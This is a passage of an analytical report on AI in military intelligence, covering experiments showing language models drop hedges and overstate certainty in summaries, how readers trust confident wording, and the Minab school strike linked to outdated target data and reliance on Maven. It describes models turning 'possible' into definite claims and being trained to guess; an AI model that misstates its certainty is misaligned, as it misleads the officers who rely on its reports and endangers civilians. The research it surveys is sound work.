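CNN's account involves no camera or radar, so it cannot be used to estimate how often image models err. But the last steps it describes could also happen with sensor data. An assistant that answers questions about Maven's detections could give a false answer about a launcher, and an officer could have AI turn that answer into a standard report. The commander would then be in the same position as the readers of the ship report. There is also the same risk of joining reports that do not belong together, as with the vehicle under the trees.

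Checking could be harder with sensor data. The officials apparently settled the question of the cargo by going back to the underlying information, but an officer who goes back to a hazy photograph of a half-hidden vehicle may be no surer afterwards. There is also less time, since a mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, while planners can follow a cargo ship for days. One advantage of a photograph is that several people can look at it together in a few seconds, whereas few of a report's readers will go through a file of intercepts.

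### The request for an inquiry

Within two days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their view that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has achieved that for errors made by people. The senators blamed the Pentagon's new AI strategy for putting speed ahead of governance, and cited the strike on the school in Minab as a second case.

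Warner's signature on the letter is not confirmation, even though he is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The letter cites "a public report", refers to "potential AI-hallucination" and adds no new evidence. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the senators wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to both cases and to any others that agencies had not disclosed. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry.

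## Experiments on how language models summarise doubt and how readers respond

It is unclear whether a chatbot dropped a qualification from the false report about the Chinese cargo ship, but researchers have given language models other texts that contain doubts and checked which doubts appear in the summaries. Fewer experiments test how readers respond to the wording. Nearly all of this work uses material from science, medicine or trivia.

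### Summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. Most summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Two coders marked whether the conclusions in each text went beyond the people or things the researchers had studied. They looked for three signs of this: numbers left out (so that "62% of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), the past tense changed to the present, and a finding turned into a recommendation.

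The change of tense matters most for a situation report. Changing "a launcher was on the track at 06:10" to "a launcher is on the track" adds the claim that the launcher has not left.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions of this kind. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 had them.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
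| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Three of these four models wrote broader summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies. Across all the models tested this way, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although the margin of error runs from almost no effect to more than triple the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee used only one wording of the instruction and can only guess at why it had this effect. Newer models also mostly did worse than older ones, so an armed force can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

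Specialists did better than the models on the same material. The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. This is a demanding comparison, because the specialists knew their subject and wrote for colleagues. A staff officer summarising forty reports overnight may not do as well.

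Peters and Chin-Yee's study shows that models stretch findings to cover more cases, but it doesn't measure how often models drop hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that weaken a claim. A broad conclusion can be true and can still contain a hedge, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the models' broad claims did contain one.

### From "possible" to definite

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change a sentence's level of certainty when they rewrite it. They had five models rewrite single sentences, 397 from research findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Another model then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. On average, the level of certainty changed in 30% to 49% of the rewrites, depending on the model. The highest rate, 75%, came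 when Google's Gemini rewrote research findings as newspaper copy.

These figures include sentences that became less certain as well as those that became more certain. Most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. At two to one, a rate of 75% would mean that half of all the sentences became more certain and a quarter became less certain. The measure is rough, since the 129 people who checked a sample of the judgements often disagreed with one another. The judging model matched their average judgement better than a typical person did, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than any single judgement.

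X-ray reports resemble imagery intelligence more than research papers do, because in both a specialist looks at a picture and writes down what it might show. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations. Alibaba's Qwen model rewrote the sentence to say that the disease was the cause. A summary that turns "launcher or tanker truck" into "launcher" makes the same error. The rates were lower for X-ray sentences than for research findings, at 24% to 38% for plain paraphrases.

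Hospital staff, like watch officers, write handover notes for the next shift. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models write such notes, and versions for patients, from 1,200 clinical documents. The researchers used automatic rules to find 9,184 statements in which a doctor had expressed a degree of doubt or ruled something out. Without special instructions, the models kept the original degree of doubt less than half the time and turned about two in five of the statements into definite claims. These figures are approximate because reviewers judged the rules to be about 82% accurate.

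Some of the marked statements named conditions that the doctor only wanted to check for, as in "rule out pneumonia". Military files contain many similar requests. A model that shortens "check the track for launchers" badly could report launchers on the track, although the request is no evidence that any are there.

Du and colleagues also tried telling the models to preserve hedged statements and not turn them into definite claims. This helped but did not prevent the problem, and Belem and colleagues found much the same with their own instructions. These results can be reconciled with Peters and Chin-Yee's because "preserve uncertain statements" specifies what a model should keep, unlike "avoid inaccuracies". A unit that writes standing instructions for a summarising tool should probably specify that uncertain statements be preserved, and then test whether the instructions work.

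Findings conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a setting of zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. In Belem and colleagues' study, always picking the most likely word made changes in certainty more frequent, mostly by making sentences more certain. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, and each result may be right for its own conditions. Neither result supports a general rule that zero is the safe setting.

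Claude's summaries were the closest to the originals in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but in another study, when a small 2025 version of Claude rewrote findings as news, 75% of its sentences expressed a different level of certainty from the original. A buyer would therefore have to test a model on the kind of document the unit writes.

The closest experiment to a military test is Nias, Aryal and colleagues' *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), funded by the US Navy's research office. Its scenarios included deciding whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage or withdraw from an adversary's vessel. Reviewers rated 240 model answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 2.2 for how clearly they communicated uncertainty, but between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness for action. About 35 answers looked strong but gave little indication of their basis. However,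 the reviewers barely agreed on the uncertainty ratings, and the study did not establish how much doubt each answer should have expressed. The reviewers' disagreement suggests that two officers may read the same answer and differ on whether it was hedged at all.

None of these tests used real intelligence reports, and most of the models were small or are now at least a year old. Summaries of many sources also have a problem that tests on single documents cannot detect. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that researchers often leave null results unpublished, and that a model summarising the literature may not correct for this as an expert would. Similarly, three patrols that see nothing may file no report, while a fourth that sees a long vehicle does, so a model could summarise the available reports perfectly and still leave the reader too sure.

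### One sighting, three summaries

In the invented example below, a patrol near a forest track radios in a sighting, and three headquarters in turn use a language model to shorten the report.

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | "06:10, long vehicle under trees, 400 metres off, saw it for ten seconds. I think there was a tube on the back. Could be a launcher, could be a tanker. Farmer says two came through last night, but he only heard them." | |
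| First summary | "At 06:10 a patrol briefly saw a long vehicle under trees, possibly a launcher. A farmer reported two vehicles passing overnight." | The tanker, the distance, "I think", and the fact that the farmer saw nothing |
| Second summary | "A patrol saw a possible launcher this morning. Local reporting indicates two vehicles." | The exact time, the short view, and the fact that "local reporting" is one man |
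| Third summary | "Patrol and local reporting indicate two launchers in the area." | "Possible", the date, and the fact that the farmer never mentioned launchers |

The "two" in the last line comes from a man who heard engines in the dark, and "launcher" comes from soldiers who saw one vehicle. No single step looks outrageous. The first summary is quite good by most standards, but it leaves out the tanker, and nobody who reads only the later versions can recover that detail.

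The remaining hedge is "indicate", which sounds careful but doesn't specify what is in doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. When a model shortened them, it mainly removed conversational hedges and kept or slightly increased the formal ones. This matters for radio traffic, intercepted calls and informants' accounts, where people express doubt with phrases like "I think" and "sort of". A model that cuts these phrases as filler also cuts information about how sure the speaker was.

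Repeated rewriting removes more doubt, but the first rewrite has the largest effect. In Belem and colleagues' medical test, the small Claude model had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each pass had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been about 67%. For research findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The first summary therefore deserves the most careful check, especially because later readers are less likely to have the original.

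A checker can work from specific questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six on certainty, such as whether a summary leaves out words like "may" and whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. These questions would expose most of the damage if the checker compared the third summary with the patrol's own words. A comparison with the second summary would not reveal the loss of the tanker, because that summary had already left it out.

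### Why the doubt disappears

Summaries drop hedges partly because the grammar survives without them. "Possible launcher on the track" still reads correctly without "possible", but not without "launcher". Someone told to halve a text looks for words they can remove without breaking its sentences, and hedges are among them. Language models learned from text in which people had made such cuts many times.

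The models that Belem and colleagues tested changed the certainty of single sentences even when they weren't asked to shorten them. For four of the five models, simplifying an X-ray sentence for a patient changed its certainty less often than paraphrasing it did. When asked for newspaper copy, some models replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered". Style can therefore affect certainty as well as length can, and a request for a "crisp commander's brief" might have a similar effect.

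Training is another likely cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers reward models for guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores 0.4 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

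They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A guess with a 40% chance of being right would then score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 on average, and the model would do better to decline.

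Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, but that doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is correct. The arithmetic explains false answers to questions better than lost hedges, because a model summarising the patrol's report has the words "could be a tanker" in front of it and doesn't need to guess. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a cause that fits summaries better. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer confident, widely applicable text, the models learn to write it. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

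The model's summary may also leave out information the model has about its own uncertainty. Before each word, the model computes a probability for every word it could write next. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 chart for GPT-4 in which these probabilities closely matched the share of right answers after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later stages. Even when the probabilities are informative, a model that gives "launcher" 55% and "tanker" 45% can write "The vehicle is a launcher", just as it would at 99%.

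In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model's explanation tends to support the answer it has already written, because every later word has to fit that answer. For example, once a model has called an object a launcher, its explanation will tend to argue that the object is one. If they are right, asking the model for the evidence before the conclusion might produce more balanced text, though they did not test this.

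### What readers conclude from the wording

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal doubt reaches its readers. They showed 301 people recruited online answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations in the models' usual style. In the second, the other 179 saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. All participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the models' internal probabilities, which the participants could not see.

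One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but the estimates of people who read the usual explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not convey most of it.

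These readers also generally thought the models were right more often than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who reasonably expected better answers, having had them from chatbots before, would have overestimated the models here. The 59% to 60% score is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on telling right answers from wrong ones.

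Readers given long explanations were more confident in the answers than readers given only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", but they were no better at spotting wrong answers. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words. Short explanations, with a median of 24 to 34 words, produced a level of confidence between the two. A threat assessment with three paragraphs of reasoning may therefore look better supported than one with a single line, even if both rest on the same photograph.

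"I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording this way, so the gain was simulated, though fairly directly, from existing answers.

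Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Quite sure" produced much more reliance than "pretty sure", which few writers would expect. All the percentages in the table are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The task was a trivia game with made-up answers, in which a wrong choice had little consequence.

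Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that expressions of doubt could improve people's decisions. They asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, followed it less often when it was wrong and got more questions right. Steyvers and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. Their participants got better at recognising doubtful answers, but knew too little about the subjects to replace those answers with better ones. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

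An analyst can usually try something else, such as getting another image or calling the patrol, so doubt may be very useful to an analyst with a drone available, even if a trivia player can't use it.

But first-person doubt is hard to keep in a formal report. If an officer pastes "I'm not sure, but this appears to be a launcher" into a brief, readers will think the officer is unsure. The officer will probably delete the phrase or replace it with "assessed as a launcher". The model that shortened the Japanese transcripts also removed this kind of conversational hedge most. Microsoft's guidance for software designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends such phrases, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

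### Three ways to get a number

Wording can reflect a model's doubt only if someone can measure it. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any model, and according to research reviewed by Steyvers and colleagues, it can give well-calibrated figures for short factual answers. They also report that this method is generally less accurate than reading the model's internal probabilities, although asking the model to check its reasoning step by step helps. The percentages can also be poorly calibrated, as they often were in the tests on image models.

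A second method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "launcher", two are "tanker" and one is "unclear", the 70% agreement is a rough measure of confidence. The software must first group answers by meaning, so that "launcher" and "missile carrier" do not count as a disagreement. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A reader who saw all three answers would know from the disagreement not to trust them.

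Comparing repeated answers fails when a model is wrong every time. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The right answer is 1, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong number. Models can lose doubt just as consistently. Peters and Chin-Yee gave some models the same texts up to three times, and the tendency to broaden conclusions did not change significantly. If ten summaries all omitted the tanker, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

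Repeated sampling also needs some randomness. If a unit sets the temperature to zero to get consistent reports, it will get nearly the same answer ten times, and the agreement will not be evidence that the answer is reliable. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, which may be acceptable for one important vehicle but not for a thousand.

The third method reads the model's internal probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A free-text answer is harder, because the probability is split among many ways of writing the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4o its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true". Internal probabilities can be miscalibrated too. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions,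 and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. Suppliers of commercial models often withhold the probabilities, but a force running an open-weight model on its own machines can read them.

| Method | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | Works with any model | The number may have little to do with the answer's reliability |
| Compare repeated answers | Exposes guesses that vary | Misses errors the model repeats |
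| Read internal probabilities | Contains information the text leaves out | Often unavailable, and training can distort it |

All three measures can mislead when a model works from a summary, however good the model is. Suppose a headquarters gives the model only the third summary of the patrol's sighting and asks how many launchers are in the area. The model could answer "two", state 98% confidence, repeat the answer ten times and have an internal probability near 1. It would be right to do so, because the summary gives two launchers and these measures show only how well the answer matches the text. But the summary is wrong about what the patrol saw. To answer the commander's question, the model would need the original report, including the ten-second view and the farmer who only heard engines.

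### From volunteers to analysts

Trained analysts might do better than the volunteers in these experiments. They learn to ask where a claim comes from, they have other sources, and colleagues may question their work. Some also know the equipment, so they may be more likely to notice a badly supported claim about a launcher than a member of the public is to notice a wrong trivia answer.

Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that expertise helped people judge the model. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% did about as well as those who rated it lower. But the participants were members of the public rating themselves, so this is weak evidence about someone with ten years' experience of reading radar images. Experiments with serving officers are a better guide, though few of them test the wording of summaries.

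The findings about the models carry over to military intelligence more easily than those about readers, because who reads a summary doesn't affect how a model writes it. The input may differ, though. Intelligence reports often use fixed terms for likelihood, which a model might preserve better than a radiologist's varied phrases. They also contain abbreviations and source codes that a general model may never have seen, and it might drop those first. Models erred in the same direction when summarising research findings, X-ray reports and clinical notes, so it would be surprising if they never did so with military reports, though the error rates could be much higher or lower.

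An intelligence agency could measure how its model's summaries treat doubt, and how readers respond, without waiting for outside researchers. It could have the model summarise a few hundred old reports and ask analysts to mark every qualification that was lost or strengthened. A second group of analysts could estimate how likely each main claim is from the summary alone, and a third group could do the same from the original. If the summary readers gave higher estimates than the others, the difference would show how much certainty the summaries had added. The agency should also test summaries written by its own staff, because people exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated when people report them in the media.

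## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed a supposed naval site in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The site had become an elementary school. An analyst had recorded doubts about the site almost seven years earlier, but in a tool that was not linked to the database that supplied the targets. Those doubts stayed in writing, unlike the doubt in the experiments on summaries, which disappeared when a model rewrote the sentence that expressed it.

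The Pentagon investigated the strike but has not published its report. The fullest account of the findings is a Bloomberg story from September, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources are officials who took part in the inquiry and more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. The New York Times (2026) and Reuters, in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), had already reported the central point, that the targeting data were out of date, on 11 March. The newsrooms may have shared some sources, but the account is still better supported than the story of the Chinese cargo ship.

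### The attack and the death tolls

When the war began that Saturday morning, staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school told parents to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less. At about 11:20 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school, and one teacher said a second followed within a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile struck the prayer room where some survivors of the first had taken shelter. These details come from the Airwars (2026) incident record.

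Reported death tolls differ. The first widely quoted figure came from Iranian state media and appeared in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer. Bloomberg gave another figure in June, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
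|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April (Airwars) | 156, revised from 168 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, June (Los Angeles Times) | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September (Los Angeles Times) | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Airwars, October (Airwars) | At least 157 | 123 |

The early totals were unreliable partly because, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month fetus. Airwars has a name for each of the 157 deaths it counts and looked for other sources to confirm the prosecutor's list. These two totals, the most carefully compiled, differ by only one.

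By September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although its own preliminary inquiry had found in March that it was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a US official had told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. A United Nations fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. If so, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the Americans were mistaken about what the building was.

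### A military label on a school

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images dates the separation to 2017 at the latest. By 2018 the images show bright walls and a football pitch. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, nevertheless told Congress in May 2026 that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

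In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark in a digital tool. Bloomberg's June story in the Los Angeles Times reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database and that the remark never reached commanders. The New York Times had reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years but did not update the database.

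That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. It holds the national lists of targets and of places that forces must not strike. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its successor, MARS, is meant to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The two now run side by side, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. At least two of the tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to MIDB. An analyst could therefore notice the change and note it in one of these tools without affecting the record that planners used.

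It is less clear what the planners could see. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the imagery did not show the school. But the walls and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show paint on a playground, or they may have shown the changes without anyone noticing. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes reviews in which specialists compare satellite images in fine detail, and reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for one. Semafor argues that without a comparison between old and current images, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

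A new photograph alone might not have shown that the building was a school. From above, a two-storey building with a pitch beside a naval base could be a barracks, and many of the language models that Vals tested mistook the school for a military target. The school's website and other public information, going back years, were less ambiguous.

Buildings make it easy to overlook the age of a record. Anyone who learns that a sighting of a mobile launcher is six hours old will suspect that the launcher has gone, but a building is still where it was, so an old record still has the right coordinates. Its use may have changed all the same. Suppose that each year 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use. The chance that a record last checked seven years ago is wrong is then

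1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07

or 7%, which would make about 70 wrong entries in a list of 1,000 targets with records of that age. The 1% is invented, and intelligence agencies watch their most important targets more closely than this. The point is that none of the 70 would look any different from the other 930. One official involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that they had been confident in their intelligence, and that Minab had shown one should never be too confident, as the Ukrainian site Focus relays.

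The Pentagon knew that its target data could be out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. From 2017, it took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, even with new satellite images. If "several thousand" means 3,000, that is at most 250 a month. At that rate, updating the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would have taken at least four months. It would have been much faster to sort the list by the date of the last proper check and start with the oldest entries.

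### What some staff expected of Maven

The Minab site entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification. Bloomberg's September story in the Los Angeles Times reports that the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Officials from the inquiry said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why these people expected that.

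Software can place a Guard Corps symbol and a recent photograph at the same coordinates without checking whether they agree. Someone who sees many kinds of data on one map may understandably assume that the software has compared them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand what the software does differently.

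Palantir denies that Maven was to blame. Its spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the quality of the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. Palantir has an interest in saying this, and officers who approved a bad target have an interest in blaming the software. Both accounts could be true, because staff can wrongly rely on a product for a check that its maker never promised. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies, so Maven probably had no such check in February, or a weaker one.

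A missing warning is informative only if the system would have given one. Take the 7% of outdated records from the example above, and an officer who believes that Maven catches nine in ten of them and raises no false alarms. For a target without a warning, the officer should put the chance of an outdated record at

(0.07 × 0.1) / (0.07 × 0.1 + 0.93) ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. If Maven does not check at all, the chance is still 7%. The officer's belief about the software has made the target look about nine times safer, although the evidence about the building is the same.

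None of these accounts shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. Maven may have ranked the site highly, since the US military used it to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, according to a March Washington Post report cited in the same article. But a high rank would hardly have been a malfunction, because commanders wanted to hit the Guard Corps' naval arm on the first day and the record described the building as one of its facilities.

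Headlines have blamed AI more than the reporting has. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", whereas Bloomberg's sources listed reliance on AI as one of several failures. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis of the whole war, former officials say almost the opposite of the title. They say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

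### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN had given a different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. They said that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

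In Bloomberg's account, staff trusted Maven to warn them and saw no warning. They treated its absence as if a check had found no problem, which is a form of automation bias. In CNN's account, officials had the warning and decided that it did not justify a delay. That is not automation bias, because they overrode the software. They may have distrusted the warning, or they may have believed it and accepted the risk.

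The two failures also need different remedies. A force can correct the first by telling staff exactly what the software checks, or by adding the missing check. Neither would help when officials already have a warning and override it. More warnings could make this worse, because people get used to dismissing them. In that case, the force would need a rule that someone must look at a current image before a flagged target can go forward, and enough people to do this.

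Officials could easily come to ignore such warnings. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of the 1,000 first-day targets had a warning, and that 7% of those 600 records, or 42, really were out of date. Someone who investigated each warning would find nothing wrong 93% of the time, and might soon regard the warnings as a formality. But at half an hour each, the 600 checks would take 300 hours, so 30 analysts could finish them in one ten-hour shift and find the 42 targets with outdated records.

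Both reports could be true. The people who built the target list may have seen the warnings in one system, while those who later worked with the list in Maven saw only the targets. The warning would then have been lost just as the analyst's 2019 remark was. If the platform that CNN's sources described was Maven, the accounts are harder to reconcile, because the staff who expected it to flag old records would have been right. A log showing which warnings appeared for the Minab site, on whose screen, and who dismissed them would settle the question.

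### Speed, staff cuts and vetting

The label had been wrong for about a decade when the war began, so the pressures of February 2026 cannot have caused the error, though they may explain why nobody caught it before the strike.

Defense One (2026) concludes from the school strike that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. That may be true in general, but the Minab case only partly supports it. The strongest case for blaming speed is that the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. But analysts who reviewed the building in earlier years were under no such pressure, and they did not change the label. The slower process would have left time to compare images or search for the site online, but it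 would have caught the mistake only if somebody had used the time to do so.

Speed also had a military purpose, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a reason to strike fixed sites quickly once a war begins, but a much weaker reason not to check them beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

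The cuts to civilian-harm staff removed one of the few checks that might have started with information from outside the target database. Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, reducing their staff by about 90% to fewer than 20 people. Cooper has said that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica reports that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators wrote that the cuts removed civilian-harm specialists from teams that develop targets.

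Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the group out of planning, so a larger team might not have seen the site either. Such reviews had become routine but not compulsory. It is uncertain whether one would have caught the error, but the odds look reasonable, because mapping the civilians around a target includes looking for schools, and this one was easy to find in public sources. The one person left would have struggled to cover the whole list. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take one reviewer about 167 hours, or a team of ten about 17 hours each.

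Target vetting, when officials check the intelligence behind a list of targets, was another chance to catch the mistake. The check covers any new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. Joint doctrine makes it optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Bloomberg also reported that Central Command vetted targets before the attack. If the school was among them, the vetting failed, perhaps because the analyst's remark was in a tool that the reviewers did not search. If it wasn't, making vetting compulsory would be an obvious improvement, though it only helps when reviewers have something to compare the database with.

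Only one error is known among more than 1,000 targets, but the number of other wrong entries in the database is unknown, so the error rate could be higher than 0.1%. The error at the school became known because so many children died and outsiders could show that it was a school. A strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a weapons store might never be investigated.

### An inquiry without a published report

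Cooper ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted it in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and Central Command was still reviewing it in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a further CNN report that an intelligence review tied to the strike was delayed.

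In October advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections on 3 November. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon describes it as ongoing, which would mean the 30 days have not begun.

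## Experiments on how far officers and analysts trust AI advice

According to accounts of the Minab strike, some staff trusted Maven to warn them about old intelligence, while senior officials ignored warnings that did appear. Interviews after an incident can't show which mistake is more common, but experiments can, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Several experiments have now used military tasks, and their results look contradictory at first. US cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore AI labels, and German soldiers produced better assessments with AI than without it.

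### Counting both kinds of error

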